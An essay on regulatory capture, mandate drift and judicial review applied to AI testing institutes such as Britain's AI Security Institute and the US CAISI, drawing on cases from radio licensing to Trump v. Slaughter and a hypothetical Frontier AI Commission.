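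Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, found that measures of a firm's risk fell in the quarter after it hired a former regulator, and that its share price tended to rise on the news. The drop in risk suggests that firms hired former regulators for their expertise, although a firm that had already decided to become more cautious might hire one for that reason. The rise in share price fits either theory. DeHaan and colleagues (2015) followed 336 Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers through 284 accounting cases between 1990 and 2007. Their results mostly support the view that lawyers who hope for a private career enforce the law harder to demonstrate their ability.

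The clearest evidence on the other side comes from patents. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found that American patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them, and were also more lenient towards other likely employers. The patents granted were also of lower quality, judging by how often later patents cited them. Patent examiners decide many cases largely alone, and outsiders can't easily see what else they could have decided, whereas the firms that might hire a trial lawyer can see her work. The revolving door therefore probably does more damage where one official exercises judgement out of sight, and testers at an AI safety institute are closer to patent examiners than to trial lawyers.

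### Giving the public a representative

The Radio Act let only licence holders and applicants go to court, and the FCC long assumed that it could represent listeners itself. In 1964 the United Church of Christ challenged that assumption by asking the FCC not to renew the licence of WLBT, a television station in Jackson, Mississippi, where nearly half the population was Black. The church had monitored the station and accused it of excluding Black residents and suppressing coverage of civil rights. The FCC ruled that the church and its local allies had no right to take part, and gave WLBT a one-year renewal without a hearing.

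In *Office of Communication of the United Church of Christ v. FCC* (1966), the appeals court in Washington ruled that responsible representatives of the audience could take part in licence renewal proceedings, and it ordered a hearing. Judge Warren Burger, later Chief Justice, reasoned that experience had shown that the FCC could not always protect listeners without their help. The FCC held the hearing and renewed WLBT's licence anyway. In 1969 the court overturned the renewal, and the owner eventually lost the station.

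The case shows that a right to take part is valuable but takes a lot of effort to use. It took a national church, volunteers who recorded a week of programmes and five years of litigation to remove one station's licence. In the 1970s citizens' groups challenged many other licence renewals but rarely won, though some stations promised changes to settle a dispute.

Paying someone to represent the public solves part of this problem. Many states created consumer advocates for utility cases in the 1970s and 1980s. Wisconsin tried a different model in 1979, a citizens' utility board that recruited members through leaflets in utility bills. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that California could not force a utility to send another group's newsletter with its bills, which made this model harder to copy. Congress authorised an office of public participation for the federal energy regulator in 1978,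 but it did not open until 2021.

Opposition in utility cases seems to lower companies' returns only modestly, and advocates depend on whoever funds them. But unlike a more precise objective, funded advocates address the cause of capture that Huntington and Bernstein identified, which is the public's loss of interest.

### Are AI oversight bodies captured?

The American and British AI institutes test models that companies choose to share. An institute that publishes a harsh finding might get access to the company's next model later, or not at all, so it has a reason to soften its findings. This concern is reasonable, but nobody has yet published evidence that either institute changed a finding to keep a company's cooperation.

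The institutes' dependence on the industry for staff is easier to see. Few people outside the leading developers know how to test a frontier model, and the institutes have recruited from those developers. The UK institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, worked at OpenAI. The banking studies suggest that such hires may bring valuable expertise, but the patent study is a reason not to let testers evaluate the models of firms they might join.

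OpenAI's support for the American centre also resembles the railroads' support for the ICC. By August 2026 OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and backing, according to ABC News. But the railroads were defending an agency that could raise their prices and restrain their competitors, and the centre can do neither. OpenAI may prefer a competent tester to an incompetent one, or a federal adviser to fifty state regulators. Both motives are compatible with the public interest, though the second could become a problem if a weak federal body replaced stronger state ones.

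So far, politicians have visibly disrupted the centre more than companies have. In April 2026 its director lost the job within days of being hired, and the replacement resigned a few months later. Critics fear that its informal reporting line to the White House will let officials mute its findings in deference to the technology industry, but showing capture would take evidence of what companies asked for and got. A more obvious problem is that the centre must both test for dangers and serve as industry's point of contact. This resembles the AEC's conflicting jobs more than the CAB's vague mandate.

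Evidence about AI legislation is more substantial. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei et al., 2024) draws on interviews with 17 experts on AI policy. Fifteen described companies influencing policy by setting the agenda, 13 through advocacy and 10 through influence over academics. The experts mostly feared missing or weak regulation, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. The interviews record informed opinion about how companies exert influence, but can't establish how much any law changed as a result.

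In June 2023 Time magazine reported that OpenAI had pressed EU officials to soften the AI Act, partly by arguing that general-purpose models should not automatically count as high-risk. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of California's current law, and Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. These examples partly meet the third condition. It is unclear whether the first two are met, because academics and members of Congress without an obvious financial interest also opposed SB 1047, and a reasonable person could think the veto was right.

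Stigler's theory would predict instead that the biggest developers would seek licences to keep out smaller rivals. Sam Altman proposed a licensing agency to the Senate in May 2023, and critics accused him of this motive. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. California and New York later passed laws that put the heaviest duties on large developers, so these laws do little to keep out newcomers. That could change if licences or expensive audits became compulsory for all developers.

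The remedy from the WLBT case would not help much against an institute that only advises, because it makes no decision for the public to challenge. A log of its dealings with companies would be more useful. If an institute had to record each request for access, each refusal or delay, and each change a developer asked for in a draft report, an inspector could later check whether its findings had moved towards the industry's position and who had caused the change. None of the laws or policy papers that set up the current institutes requires such a log.

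## Drift: how a mandate changes without being amended

A mandate can change direction without pressure from industry. In the 1970s, the Civil Aeronautics Board, under new chairmen, began to let airlines compete before Congress had changed the test the board applied.

Most people now think that change was a good one, but the same mechanism can work in any direction. This leaves anyone drafting a mandate with the question of what else, if anything, will constrain the agency if the wording doesn't.

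### A policy on a line

In *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (1987), McCubbins, Noll and Weingast explained bureaucratic drift, in which an agency can move away from what the legislators who created it wanted and stay there. In 1989, Murray Horn and Kenneth Shepsle drew attention to the danger of coalitional drift, in which the next set of politicians moves the agency.

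Suppose Congress wants a body to test AI models, and policy is scored from 0 (no testing) to 10 (an exhaustive review of every model). Policy is now at 1. The House wants 4, the Senate 6 and the President 8. They settle on a law at 5, which all three prefer to 1.

The President then appoints a director who shares his view, and she moves the policy to 8. Congress could pass a new law restoring 5, but the President would veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. So the policy stays at 8. The House is now worse off than if it had never legislated, because 8 is four points from what it wants, while the original policy of 1 was only three points away.

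The director's discretion is as wide as the disagreement among the three people who could correct her. She can choose anything between 4 and 8, because any move within that range that pleases one of them displeases another. If she chose 9, all three would prefer 8 and could pass a law to get it. If she chose 3, all three would prefer 4 and could do the same.

If the law also requires the policy to stay within one point of 5, and courts enforce the limit, the director can move the policy to 6 but no further.

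Suppose instead that the law expires after five years unless the House, the Senate and the President all renew it, and that policy falls back to 1 if it expires. With policy at 8, the House would rather let the law expire, and it can do so alone by not renewing it. To avoid this, the director has to move policy to 7 or lower before the renewal, and a House that bargains hard might get its original 5 back.

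| Safeguard in the law | Policies that will survive | Where this director ends up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 to 8 | 8 |
| Expiry after five years, with policy falling back to 1 | 4 to 8 at first, 4 to 7 at renewal | 8, then 7 or lower |
| Limit of one point either side of 5, enforced by courts | 4 to 6 | 6 |

The expiry date gives the House leverage only because the fallback is tolerable. If lapsing meant a score of 0, the House would be four points from its goal either way, and threatening to let the law lapse would give it very little leverage.

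Next, voters elect a President who wants 2, and he replaces the director. Without any safeguard, her successor moves the policy from 8 to 2, where the new President's veto protects it, even though nobody has amended the mandate. With the enforceable limit, the policy moves from 6 to 4.

Real statutes rarely contain anything as exact as "within one point of 5". A court that has only "public interest" to enforce would probably accept most positions on the line, so the text would restrain almost nobody. The model also treats each chamber as one person with a fixed preference, while real chambers trade votes across subjects. It still helps explain why a loose mandate is most dangerous when the branches of government disagree.

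Horn and Shepsle argued that reducing one kind of drift tends to increase the other. If politicians can easily dismiss the director, she can't stray far from their wishes, but whoever wins the next election will have the same control over her successor. If they protect her from dismissal, neither they nor the next President can redirect her.

### Holding an agency in place

Legislators can't watch every decision, so they build restraints into the agency when they create it. *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (McCubbins, Noll and colleagues, 1989) treats these restraints as an advance agreement among legislators and the President that limits how far each can later take advantage of the others.

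Procedures are the most common restraint. An American agency that wants to issue a regulation generally has to publish a proposal, invite comments and explain its final choice. Lawyers usually defend these steps as fair to the people affected. McCubbins and his co-authors added a political purpose: legislators learn about a policy while it is still easy to stop. Procedures also favour whoever holds the procedural rights. The Radio Act let licence holders and applicants go to court but not listeners, which tilted policy regardless of who ran the commission. Procedures also cause delay, which suits people who like the current policy but could be a serious problem for a body overseeing AI models that developers replace every few months.

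Legislators also rely on complaints. In 1984 McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz compared this to waiting for a fire alarm instead of sending out patrols. It saves legislators effort and brings them the cases voters care about, but it works only if someone can see the problem and has a reason to report it. A company notices at once when its regulator seems too harsh, and it has lawyers. People whom a lenient regulator has put at risk may not find out for years, as bank examinations showed. Complaints are therefore much better at correcting regulators who are too harsh than those who are too lenient.

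Deadlines help with neglect, because they give outsiders something definite to sue over when an agency does nothing. They can also be clumsy. Terry Moe describes how unions, worried about future administrations, burdened the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US workplace safety regulator, with awkward devices to force it to act. In exchange for compromising, business groups got a fragmented structure. He thinks the structure of the Consumer Product Safety Commission was "a means of political attack and defense" and had little to do with product safety. An agency's opponents help design it, and some of the restraints are meant to make it fail.

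Expiry dates have a similar weakness, since they give power to anyone willing to let a law lapse. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let American investigators obtain business records with a secret court's approval, lapsed in March 2020. Both chambers passed different versions of a renewal, President Trump threatened a veto, and the power has not come back in that form. Opponents welcomed the lapse, but it resulted more from failed bargaining than from a decision to end the power.

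The best-known device against coalitional drift is the fixed term, which Lewis (2018) lists among the choices that make some agencies more independent than others. Board members serve fixed terms that end in different years, the President can dismiss them only for cause, and some agencies also have their own revenue or run their own lawsuits. A new President facing such a board had to wait for seats to fall vacant. In the example, a President who wanted 2 would have moved the policy slowly, and perhaps not all the way before he left office.

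That device has now mostly gone in the United States.

### *Trump v. Slaughter*

The Federal Trade Commission has five members, with no more than three from one party. Congress gave them seven-year terms and allowed the President to remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He wrote that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance.

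Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, which had little choice because the Supreme Court had upheld the same protection for the same commission in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). The Court had reasoned that the FTC's work was partly legislative and partly judicial, not executive. It overruled that decision by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026.

Chief Justice Roberts started from the Constitution, which gives the executive power to "a President". He reasoned that the President needs subordinates because nobody can execute the laws alone, and that he can't answer for subordinates whom he can't dismiss. Roberts relied on the first Congress, which, on his reading, concluded after a debate in 1789 that the President could remove department heads. He also relied on *Myers v. United States* (1926), in which the Court held that the President could fire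 a postmaster without the Senate's consent. He concluded that the FTC exercises executive power, calling the question "not a close case", because the agency makes binding rules, judges alleged violations itself and sues companies in federal court.

Roberts used the FTC's open standards as evidence that its power is executive. He pointed to its job of giving content to the "startlingly abstract idea" of unfair or deceptive practices, and to a law under which it makes rules on gasoline sales "in the public interest". Filling in such phrases, he wrote, is "executive through and through". On this reasoning, the President has a stronger claim to decide what a mandate means when Congress leaves more of it undecided.

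Justice Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, argued that the Constitution does not mention removal apart from impeachment, that the founders disagreed about it, and that Congress and more than a dozen Presidents had relied on the 1935 decision. She thought some decisions, such as how to manage nuclear energy, should depend on expertise as well as on who won the last election. Roberts replied that independent agencies had been free of the President but never of politics, and that they often became more subservient to Congress. He also doubted that Slaughter's position had any limit, because if Congress could "reasonably" protect any official from removal, it could take over most of the government.

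Both sides have a point about drift. Humphrey was a conservative former congressman with close ties to the timber industry, and President Roosevelt dismissed him because he stood in the way of the New Deal, which voters had just endorsed. Humphrey died during the lawsuit over his dismissal, but the 1935 ruling let later commissioners like him outlast an election, which is hard to defend as respect for expertise. But the new rule lets a new President change the direction of every commission on the same day.

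Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result but worried about that consequence. Congress may have granted such broad powers only because it expected independent commissioners to use them. He conceded that this is uncertain, since Congress has also given broad powers to departments whose heads never had protection. To take the powers back, Congress would have to pass a law, which a President who wanted to keep them would veto. Gorsuch called this a "ratchet effect", because a bare majority can give a power away but recovering it may take two-thirds of each chamber. This is the line example again, with the President at 8. Gorsuch proposed that courts enforce limits on delegation more strictly.

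### What is left of independence

The decision covers only FTC commissioners, but dozens of boards have similar protections. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that those protections are now legally precarious. Members of at least eight independent agencies had sued over dismissals since January 2025. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) notes that the agencies affected include those that protect people from workplace discrimination and unsafe products.

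The Federal Reserve is the main exception. The same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court ruled against the President's attempt to fire a Federal Reserve governor. The Congressional Research Service reads the ruling as upholding the governors' protection from dismissal because of the central bank's distinct history. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes a narrower ruling, that the administration had failed to let the governor argue her case. The Court left for later cases whether tax court judges and lower-ranking officials are protected from dismissal.

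The ruling may also leave room for an independent AI testing body, because Roberts accepted that not every office Congress creates has executive power. Drawing on a 1976 precedent, he contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may simply help Congress to legislate. He also wrote that Congress may set up independent agencies to assist with its own functions. A commission that licensed AI models would plainly be executive, so the President could remove its members at will. A testing institute that reported to Congress and had no power to issue orders might keep its independence. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, cannot bind companies now, so it would lose little legal authority if it were moved under Congress. But it might lose access to classified information and to the officials who act on its findings.

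Congress can still restrain agencies without relying on job security for their members. The Congressional Research Service points out that the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules for agencies. Congress could require a quorum, or require four votes out of five so that a commission split three to two between the parties would need support from the minority.

These voting rules guard against an agency that does too much. If a President fires the two minority members, a commission that needs four votes cannot act, which may be what he wants. Gwynne Wilcox's dismissal from the National Labor Relations Board in January 2025 left the board without the three members it needed to decide cases for most of that year. For AI oversight, where the bigger fear is usually that nobody acts, a duty to act by a set date is more useful than a rule about how many people must agree.

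### From "safety" to "security" in Britain

The AI safety institutes are the clearest example of drift because almost no text defines their mandates. Ministers and officials wrote their instructions and can rewrite them.

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He told it to concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and gave it a new team to work with the Home Office on criminal uses of AI such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The government announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It justified this by saying that citizens needed protection from people who would use AI against them, and that public confidence would help the economy grow. Kyle also insisted that the institute's work would not change.

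That last assurance was only partly right. The founding paper of 2023 had listed AI's effects on society as a subject for testing, so leaving out bias narrowed the remit, even though the objective of minimising surprise stayed the same. Critics also noticed that the change came three days after the US Vice President, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety", and Britain then declined to sign the summit's declaration.

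Even so, this looks like legitimate redirection. Labour had won an election seven months earlier, a minister announced the change under his own name and gave reasons, and Parliament could question him. Parliament had never legislated for the old priorities. The institute also kept studying the possibility that people could lose control of AI systems, so outsiders could infer less from the new name than it seemed.

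### The American centre, 2025–2026

The Commerce Department made a larger change in June 2025, when it turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The centre's new tasks included ensuring American dominance of AI standards (Robertson, *US removes 'safety' from AI Safety Institute*).

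The department had created the institute at President Biden's direction, and a new President with different views had just won an election. The change passes the same test as Kyle's decision, because the administration published the new instructions, gave a reason that voters could accept or reject, and kept the testing of cyber, biological and chemical dangers. The objection is to the arrangement that made the change so easy. Members of Congress who preferred the old institute had no law to cite, whereas the House in the line example could at least cite a law that set the line at 5.

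The change of name in autumn 2026 had even less to do with the centre's work. It followed President Trump's September order on terminology. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports his reason, that "super intelligence" is "much more accurate", and explains that the word usually refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. If officials ever read the centre's remit in that sense, its scope would shrink to systems that may not exist, without anyone having decided to narrow it.

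The choice of director is harder to judge. In April 2026 the department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI. ABC News says he was hired and then fired within days, whereas Mitchell's sources say he was still being onboarded when the department chose Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's science office. An official told Mitchell only that the department had decided to move in a different direction. Nobody has published evidence that Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon at the time led the department to replace him, though the timing makes that an obvious suspicion. TechNews (2026), a Taiwanese news site, reported that Fall resigned in July after three months. An elected government is entitled to choose its own director, but a centre that loses its incoming director in April and his replacement in July, with no fixed term for the next, can hardly build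 habits or expertise that would survive a change of mood in the White House.

### The order to stop publishing

In June 2026 administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while the government implemented the President's order on frontier model testing. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which drew on a Wall Street Journal story, linked the pause to growing concern that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

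That concern is a good reason to withhold some findings, since a report that explains how to get past a model's safeguards could help an attacker, but it is a poor reason to withhold all of them. The centre had published two assessments of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The first, in September 2025, reported security weaknesses. The second, in May 2026, compared a newer model's abilities with those of American models, and a comparison of that kind gives an attacker little help.

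Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, made this argument to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser. Budd (2026) supported the National Security Agency's role in testing models, but asked them to let the centre publish as much as possible, because published findings help researchers and show how American models compare with Chinese ones.

His letter is an example of oversight by complaint and its limits. Congress learned of the pause because somebody talked to a newspaper, and a senator from the President's own party objected within three weeks. The pause was supposed to last only while officials put the order into effect, and the administration had reportedly finished its testing framework in early August. But the centre was still not publishing in November, and nobody could enforce the time limit.

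This change is the hardest to defend as democratic redirection. Officials made it privately and no published instruction records it, so voters can't approve or punish a choice they were not supposed to hear about. The White House replied to the newspaper that many agencies contribute to the President's AI agenda. If Congress wants to prevent a repeat, it could create a statutory duty to publish, with an exception for dangerous details. That duty would survive *Slaughter* because it limits what the agency does and leaves the President free to dismiss whoever runs it.

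### Who runs the centre?

In October 2026 the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a story in The Information. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes decisions on AI. But a Commerce official said Lutnick himself had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre six months earlier. If so, Cairncross was already helping to manage it when he stopped the reports.

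The official reason is plausible. The centre had only a marginal role in several important decisions earlier in the year, and a testing body is of little use if nobody consults it. The President is also entitled to direct the centre and, on the Supreme Court's reasoning, far more powerful agencies.

The Court defended presidential control because it lets people see who is responsible. Roberts quoted Alexander Hamilton's warning that having several people in charge "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". By November, however, the centre formally belonged to one department, its staff were reporting informally to the White House, and the head of its parent institute was acting as its director. If the centre softened a finding about a dangerous model, a voter could blame at least four officials, and no document would show which of them had made the decision.

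## What courts can and cannot supply

Congress once let judges decide what the public interest required of a radio station. Under the Radio Act of 1927, the appeals court in Washington could take new evidence about a licence and make whatever order it thought just. In 1930 the Supreme Court refused to hear an appeal from one of those orders, reasoning that the lower court had acted as a "superior and revising agency" rather than a court. According to the Federal Judicial Center, Congress responded by limiting judges to deciding questions of law and whether the Federal Radio Commission had substantial evidence for its findings.

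American judges have kept roughly to that role ever since, leaving the policy choice to the agency. In 1938 one radio expert found that the appeals court had set aside the radio commission's findings in only one case in seven years. Judges later became stricter with agencies, but a challenger still has to pass several tests before they look at the decision itself.

A hypothetical order can illustrate each test. Suppose Congress creates a Frontier AI Commission to protect the public from large-scale death and destruction caused by advanced AI, and lets it halt a model's release "when the public interest requires". A developer, Larkfield, is about to release a model called Heron. The commission orders Larkfield to wait and gives three reasons in a two-page document: in tests, Heron helped untrained people plan the production of a dangerous virus; it would put many call-centre workers out of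 a job; and its answers to political questions lean one way.

### Who may sue

Federal judges hear a case only if the plaintiff has suffered, or is about to suffer, a concrete injury that the decision caused and a ruling could remedy. Larkfield qualifies because it loses sales every day. A rival might have qualified if the commission had let Heron go ahead. In *FCC v. Sanders Brothers* (1940), the Supreme Court let a radio station appeal against a competitor's permit, even though losing business to a competitor was not by itself a reason to refuse the permit. The station had money at stake, which gave it a motive to show the court where the FCC had gone wrong.

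People who think a regulator has been too lenient have much more trouble getting a court to hear their case. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), doctors who opposed abortion challenged decisions that made an abortion pill easier to get. The Supreme Court unanimously turned them away because they neither prescribed nor used the drug and could not show that the decisions would injure them. In *NRC v. Texas* (2025), the state and a local landowner challenged a licence to store nuclear waste in west Texas. The Court held that neither could sue over it because neither had been a party to the licensing proceedings. The landowner had asked to join the proceedings, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had refused.

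So if the AI commission approved Heron, virologists who believed its testers had missed something would probably lack standing to sue. Someone who caught a virus made with Heron's help might have standing, but far too late to prevent the harm. Congress could let outsiders take part in the commission's proceedings and appeal afterwards, as listeners can in broadcasting, but it can't waive the need for a concrete injury.

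### Is there a decision to review?

In *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), the Supreme Court held that an agency's action is final, and so open to challenge, if the agency has finished deciding and legal consequences follow from the action. The order halting Heron meets both conditions. A telephone call asking Larkfield to wait, like the officials' request to OpenAI in June 2026, would meet neither.

An agency can't avoid court review just by acting informally, though. On 27 February 2026 the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced in an online post that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that he had no such power and asked a judge to assume that he hadn't meant it literally. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the post was a final decision, because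 the head of the department had issued it with immediate effect and contractors had reason to fear losing work if they ignored it. The court added that if a lack of authority made an action unreviewable, agencies could escape review by breaking the law.

Courts usually do not review advice. In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), opponents of closing the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard sued over a later version of the base-closing process that Congress created in 1988. The Supreme Court held that the commission's report was only a recommendation, because the President could reject it, and that the President is not an "agency" under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law for challenging agency actions. If a testing centre advised the President to stop Heron and the President did, Larkfield could not use that law against the centre or the President.

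Courts can review advice if a statute gives it force. *Bennett* concerned an opinion by wildlife officials on how much water to keep in two reservoirs for endangered fish. The agency that ran the reservoirs could in theory ignore the opinion, but it would have risked breaking the law.

A regulator's decision not to act is the hardest kind to challenge in court. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing execution asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from carrying out lethal injections with drugs it had never approved for that purpose. The agency refused, and the Supreme Court held that judges should presume they can't review a decision not to enforce the law. An agency can't pursue every violation, and judges are badly placed to say which ones deserve its money and staff. Judges can review such a decision if the statute limits the agency's choice about when to enforce.

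The Court narrowed the remedy further in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), a case about off-road vehicles on protected land. Judges can order an agency to take a specific step that the law requires, but not to do its job better in general. A duty to "protect the public interest" therefore gives a plaintiff almost nothing to enforce if the AI commission never examines Heron. A duty to test every frontier model within 30 days of notification would be enforceable, at least by a plaintiff with a concrete injury.

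### Did Congress hand over too much?

Larkfield could argue that the whole Act is unconstitutional. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and "when the public interest requires" seems too vague to qualify.

The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *New York Central Securities Corp. v. United States* (1932). A minority shareholder objected to a law that let the Interstate Commerce Commission approve one railway's lease of another if it found the lease in the public interest. The Court reasoned that the phrase did set a standard, because the rest of the Transportation Act was about adequate and efficient railway service.

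Three years later, in *Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States* (1935), the Court unanimously struck down part of the National Industrial Recovery Act for going too far. That part let trade groups draft codes of "fair competition", which became binding once the President approved them. The live poultry code for New York, for example, stopped slaughterhouses from letting buyers pick out individual chickens. The Court contrasted the codes with radio licensing, where "public interest" applied to one industry with a limited number of frequencies, and a commission had to hold hearings and weigh evidence. The Recovery Act covered the whole economy and required no comparable procedure.

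The Court has only twice struck down laws for giving the executive too much discretion, both times in 1935. One of those cases, *Schechter*, still matters for AI because some officials would like the industry to write its own safety standards. A voluntary industry body raises no delegation problem. But a law that made developers' own safety code binding on everyone, with only the President's signature as a check, would look a lot like the poultry code struck down in *Schechter*.

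The best-known test of the phrase "public interest" came after the FCC restricted contracts between stations and the big networks. NBC and CBS had barred many of their affiliates from carrying other networks' programmes, so thousands of people could not hear the 1939 World Series, for which a third network held the broadcasting rights. In *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the FCC's rules and found the phrase definite enough in its context. It read the phrase as the interest of listeners in "the larger and more effective use of radio", words from elsewhere in the Communications Act. Justice Frankfurter added that an itemised list of powers would have tied the FCC to specific details in an industry that was changing quickly.

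He was much less interested in whether the rules were good. If the networks thought them unwise, he wrote, they had "selected the wrong forum". But the FCC had earned some trust, since it had held 73 days of hearings, heard 96 witnesses and postponed the rules several times.

The latest major attempt to revive the doctrine also involved the FCC, which collects money from telephone companies to subsidise service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Congress told it to collect a "sufficient" amount for that purpose but set no numerical cap. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court upheld the scheme six to three. Justice Kagan reasoned that "sufficient" sets both a minimum and a maximum, and that the statute describes which services deserve support. She rejected a rule requiring a numerical cap, because Congress could satisfy it with a figure too high to restrain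 anyone. Justice Gorsuch, in dissent, thought the Court had let Congress give away its power to tax.

Larkfield would probably lose this argument too, though the case could be close. The majority in *Consumers' Research* repeated that Congress must give more guidance when an agency's power reaches the whole economy, and a power to halt general-purpose AI models comes close to that. The Act's stated purpose would help the commission a good deal, because without it a judge would have to infer what the phrase was about from the rest of the Act.

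### Does the Act allow this order?

The same stated purpose would limit the commission in dealing with Larkfield. The leading case is *NAACP v. FPC* (1976). Civil rights groups asked the Federal Power Commission to require the gas and electricity companies it regulated to stop discriminating in employment, because its statutes told it to act in the public interest. The Supreme Court agreed that ending discrimination was important, but held that Congress does not hand a regulator "a broad license to promote the general public welfare" just by telling it to serve the public interest. The phrase takes its meaning from the statute's purposes, which here were plentiful supplies of gas and electricity at reasonable prices.

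The Court left the commission a smaller role that fit those purposes. The commission could refuse to let companies pass the costs of discrimination, such as legal judgments or back pay, on to customers through their bills. The Court also noted that the FCC could justify equal employment rules, because a station's hiring might affect whether its programmes served minority listeners.

On that reasoning, the commission's second reason for halting Heron fails, because lost call-centre jobs, though serious, are not large-scale death and destruction. The third reason is weaker still. In the network case, Frankfurter wrote that Congress had not authorised the FCC to choose among applicants based on their "political, economic or social views", and a judge would be reluctant to find such a power in another open-ended phrase. Either reason might have survived if Congress had left out the purpose, or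 had listed "economic welfare" and "fairness" among the Act's aims.

Until 2024, the commission could have relied on the *Chevron* doctrine, under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute even if they would have read it differently. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* that year in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, a case brought by herring fishermen who objected to paying for observers on their boats when the law did not clearly require it. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means.

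The change affects disputed definitions more than open standards. Chief Justice Roberts accepted that Congress sometimes deliberately gives an agency discretion, either by telling it to define a term or by using a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". Judges then determine the limits of that discretion and check that the agency reasoned properly within them. Suppose the Act covers only a "frontier model" and Larkfield argues that Heron isn't one. A judge would now settle that question without deferring to the commission, unless Congress had told the commission to define the term. The commission would still have a good deal of room to decide whether a given risk of a virus made a halt necessary.

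Larkfield might also raise the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authority from Congress to make decisions of vast economic or political importance. Justice Murphy made a similar objection in his dissent in the network case, arguing that control over the networks' business was important enough "to warrant explicit mention" in the statute.

The Court was divided over the major questions doctrine in its latest decision on it, *Learning Resources v. Trump* (February 2026). It held, six to three, that a 1977 emergency powers law letting the President "regulate" imports did not let him impose tariffs. Roberts and two colleagues relied partly on the doctrine and saw no exception for emergencies or foreign affairs. The other three justices in the majority thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. The dissenters thought that the law allowed tariffs and that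 the doctrine doesn't apply to foreign affairs.

The doctrine would probably not matter for Heron, because the Act expressly lets the commission halt a release. It would matter if the commission used "public interest" to ration every company's computing power, or if an older agency tried to license AI models under a consumer protection law written before such models existed.

### Were the reasons good enough?

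Of the commission's three reasons, only the virus remains. The Supreme Court held in *SEC v. Chenery* (1943) that a judge can uphold an agency's order only on the grounds the agency gave. If the commission had relied on all three reasons together, the judge would normally send the order back, even if the virus alone could have justified it. The commission could then reissue the order with better reasons. The Securities and Exchange Commission did much the same after losing *Chenery*, and in 1947 the Supreme Court upheld its second attempt.

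The standard for good reasons comes from *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). An agency acts arbitrarily if it considers factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, ignores an important part of the problem, contradicts its own evidence or gives an implausible explanation. In that case, federal regulators had required new cars to protect passengers automatically, with either airbags or self-fastening seat belts, and had estimated that this would prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. In 1981, under a new President, they dropped the requirement because carmakers planned to fit nearly every car with automatic belts that people could easily detach. The Supreme Court found this explanation inadequate, chiefly because the regulators had never considered requiring airbags alone.

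Justice Rehnquist, writing for four justices who disagreed with part of the decision, thought a change of administration was a perfectly reasonable basis for reconsidering a rule. The Court moved some way toward his view in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009). For decades the FCC had tolerated single swear words on live television. It reversed that policy in 2004 and later objected to remarks by Cher and Nicole Richie at two awards shows. The Court held, by five votes to four, that an agency changing its policy must admit the change and give good reasons for it, but need not prove that the new policy is better than the old one. The agency owes a fuller explanation if it is contradicting its earlier findings of fact or if people have relied on the old policy.

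The same dispute returned in 2012, and this time the Court set aside the FCC's action because broadcasters had no fair notice, when the programmes aired, that a brief expletive or a moment of nudity would break the rules. The fair notice requirement is valuable under a vague mandate. The AI commission could suddenly tighten its view of the public interest, but it couldn't fine Larkfield for failing to anticipate the change.

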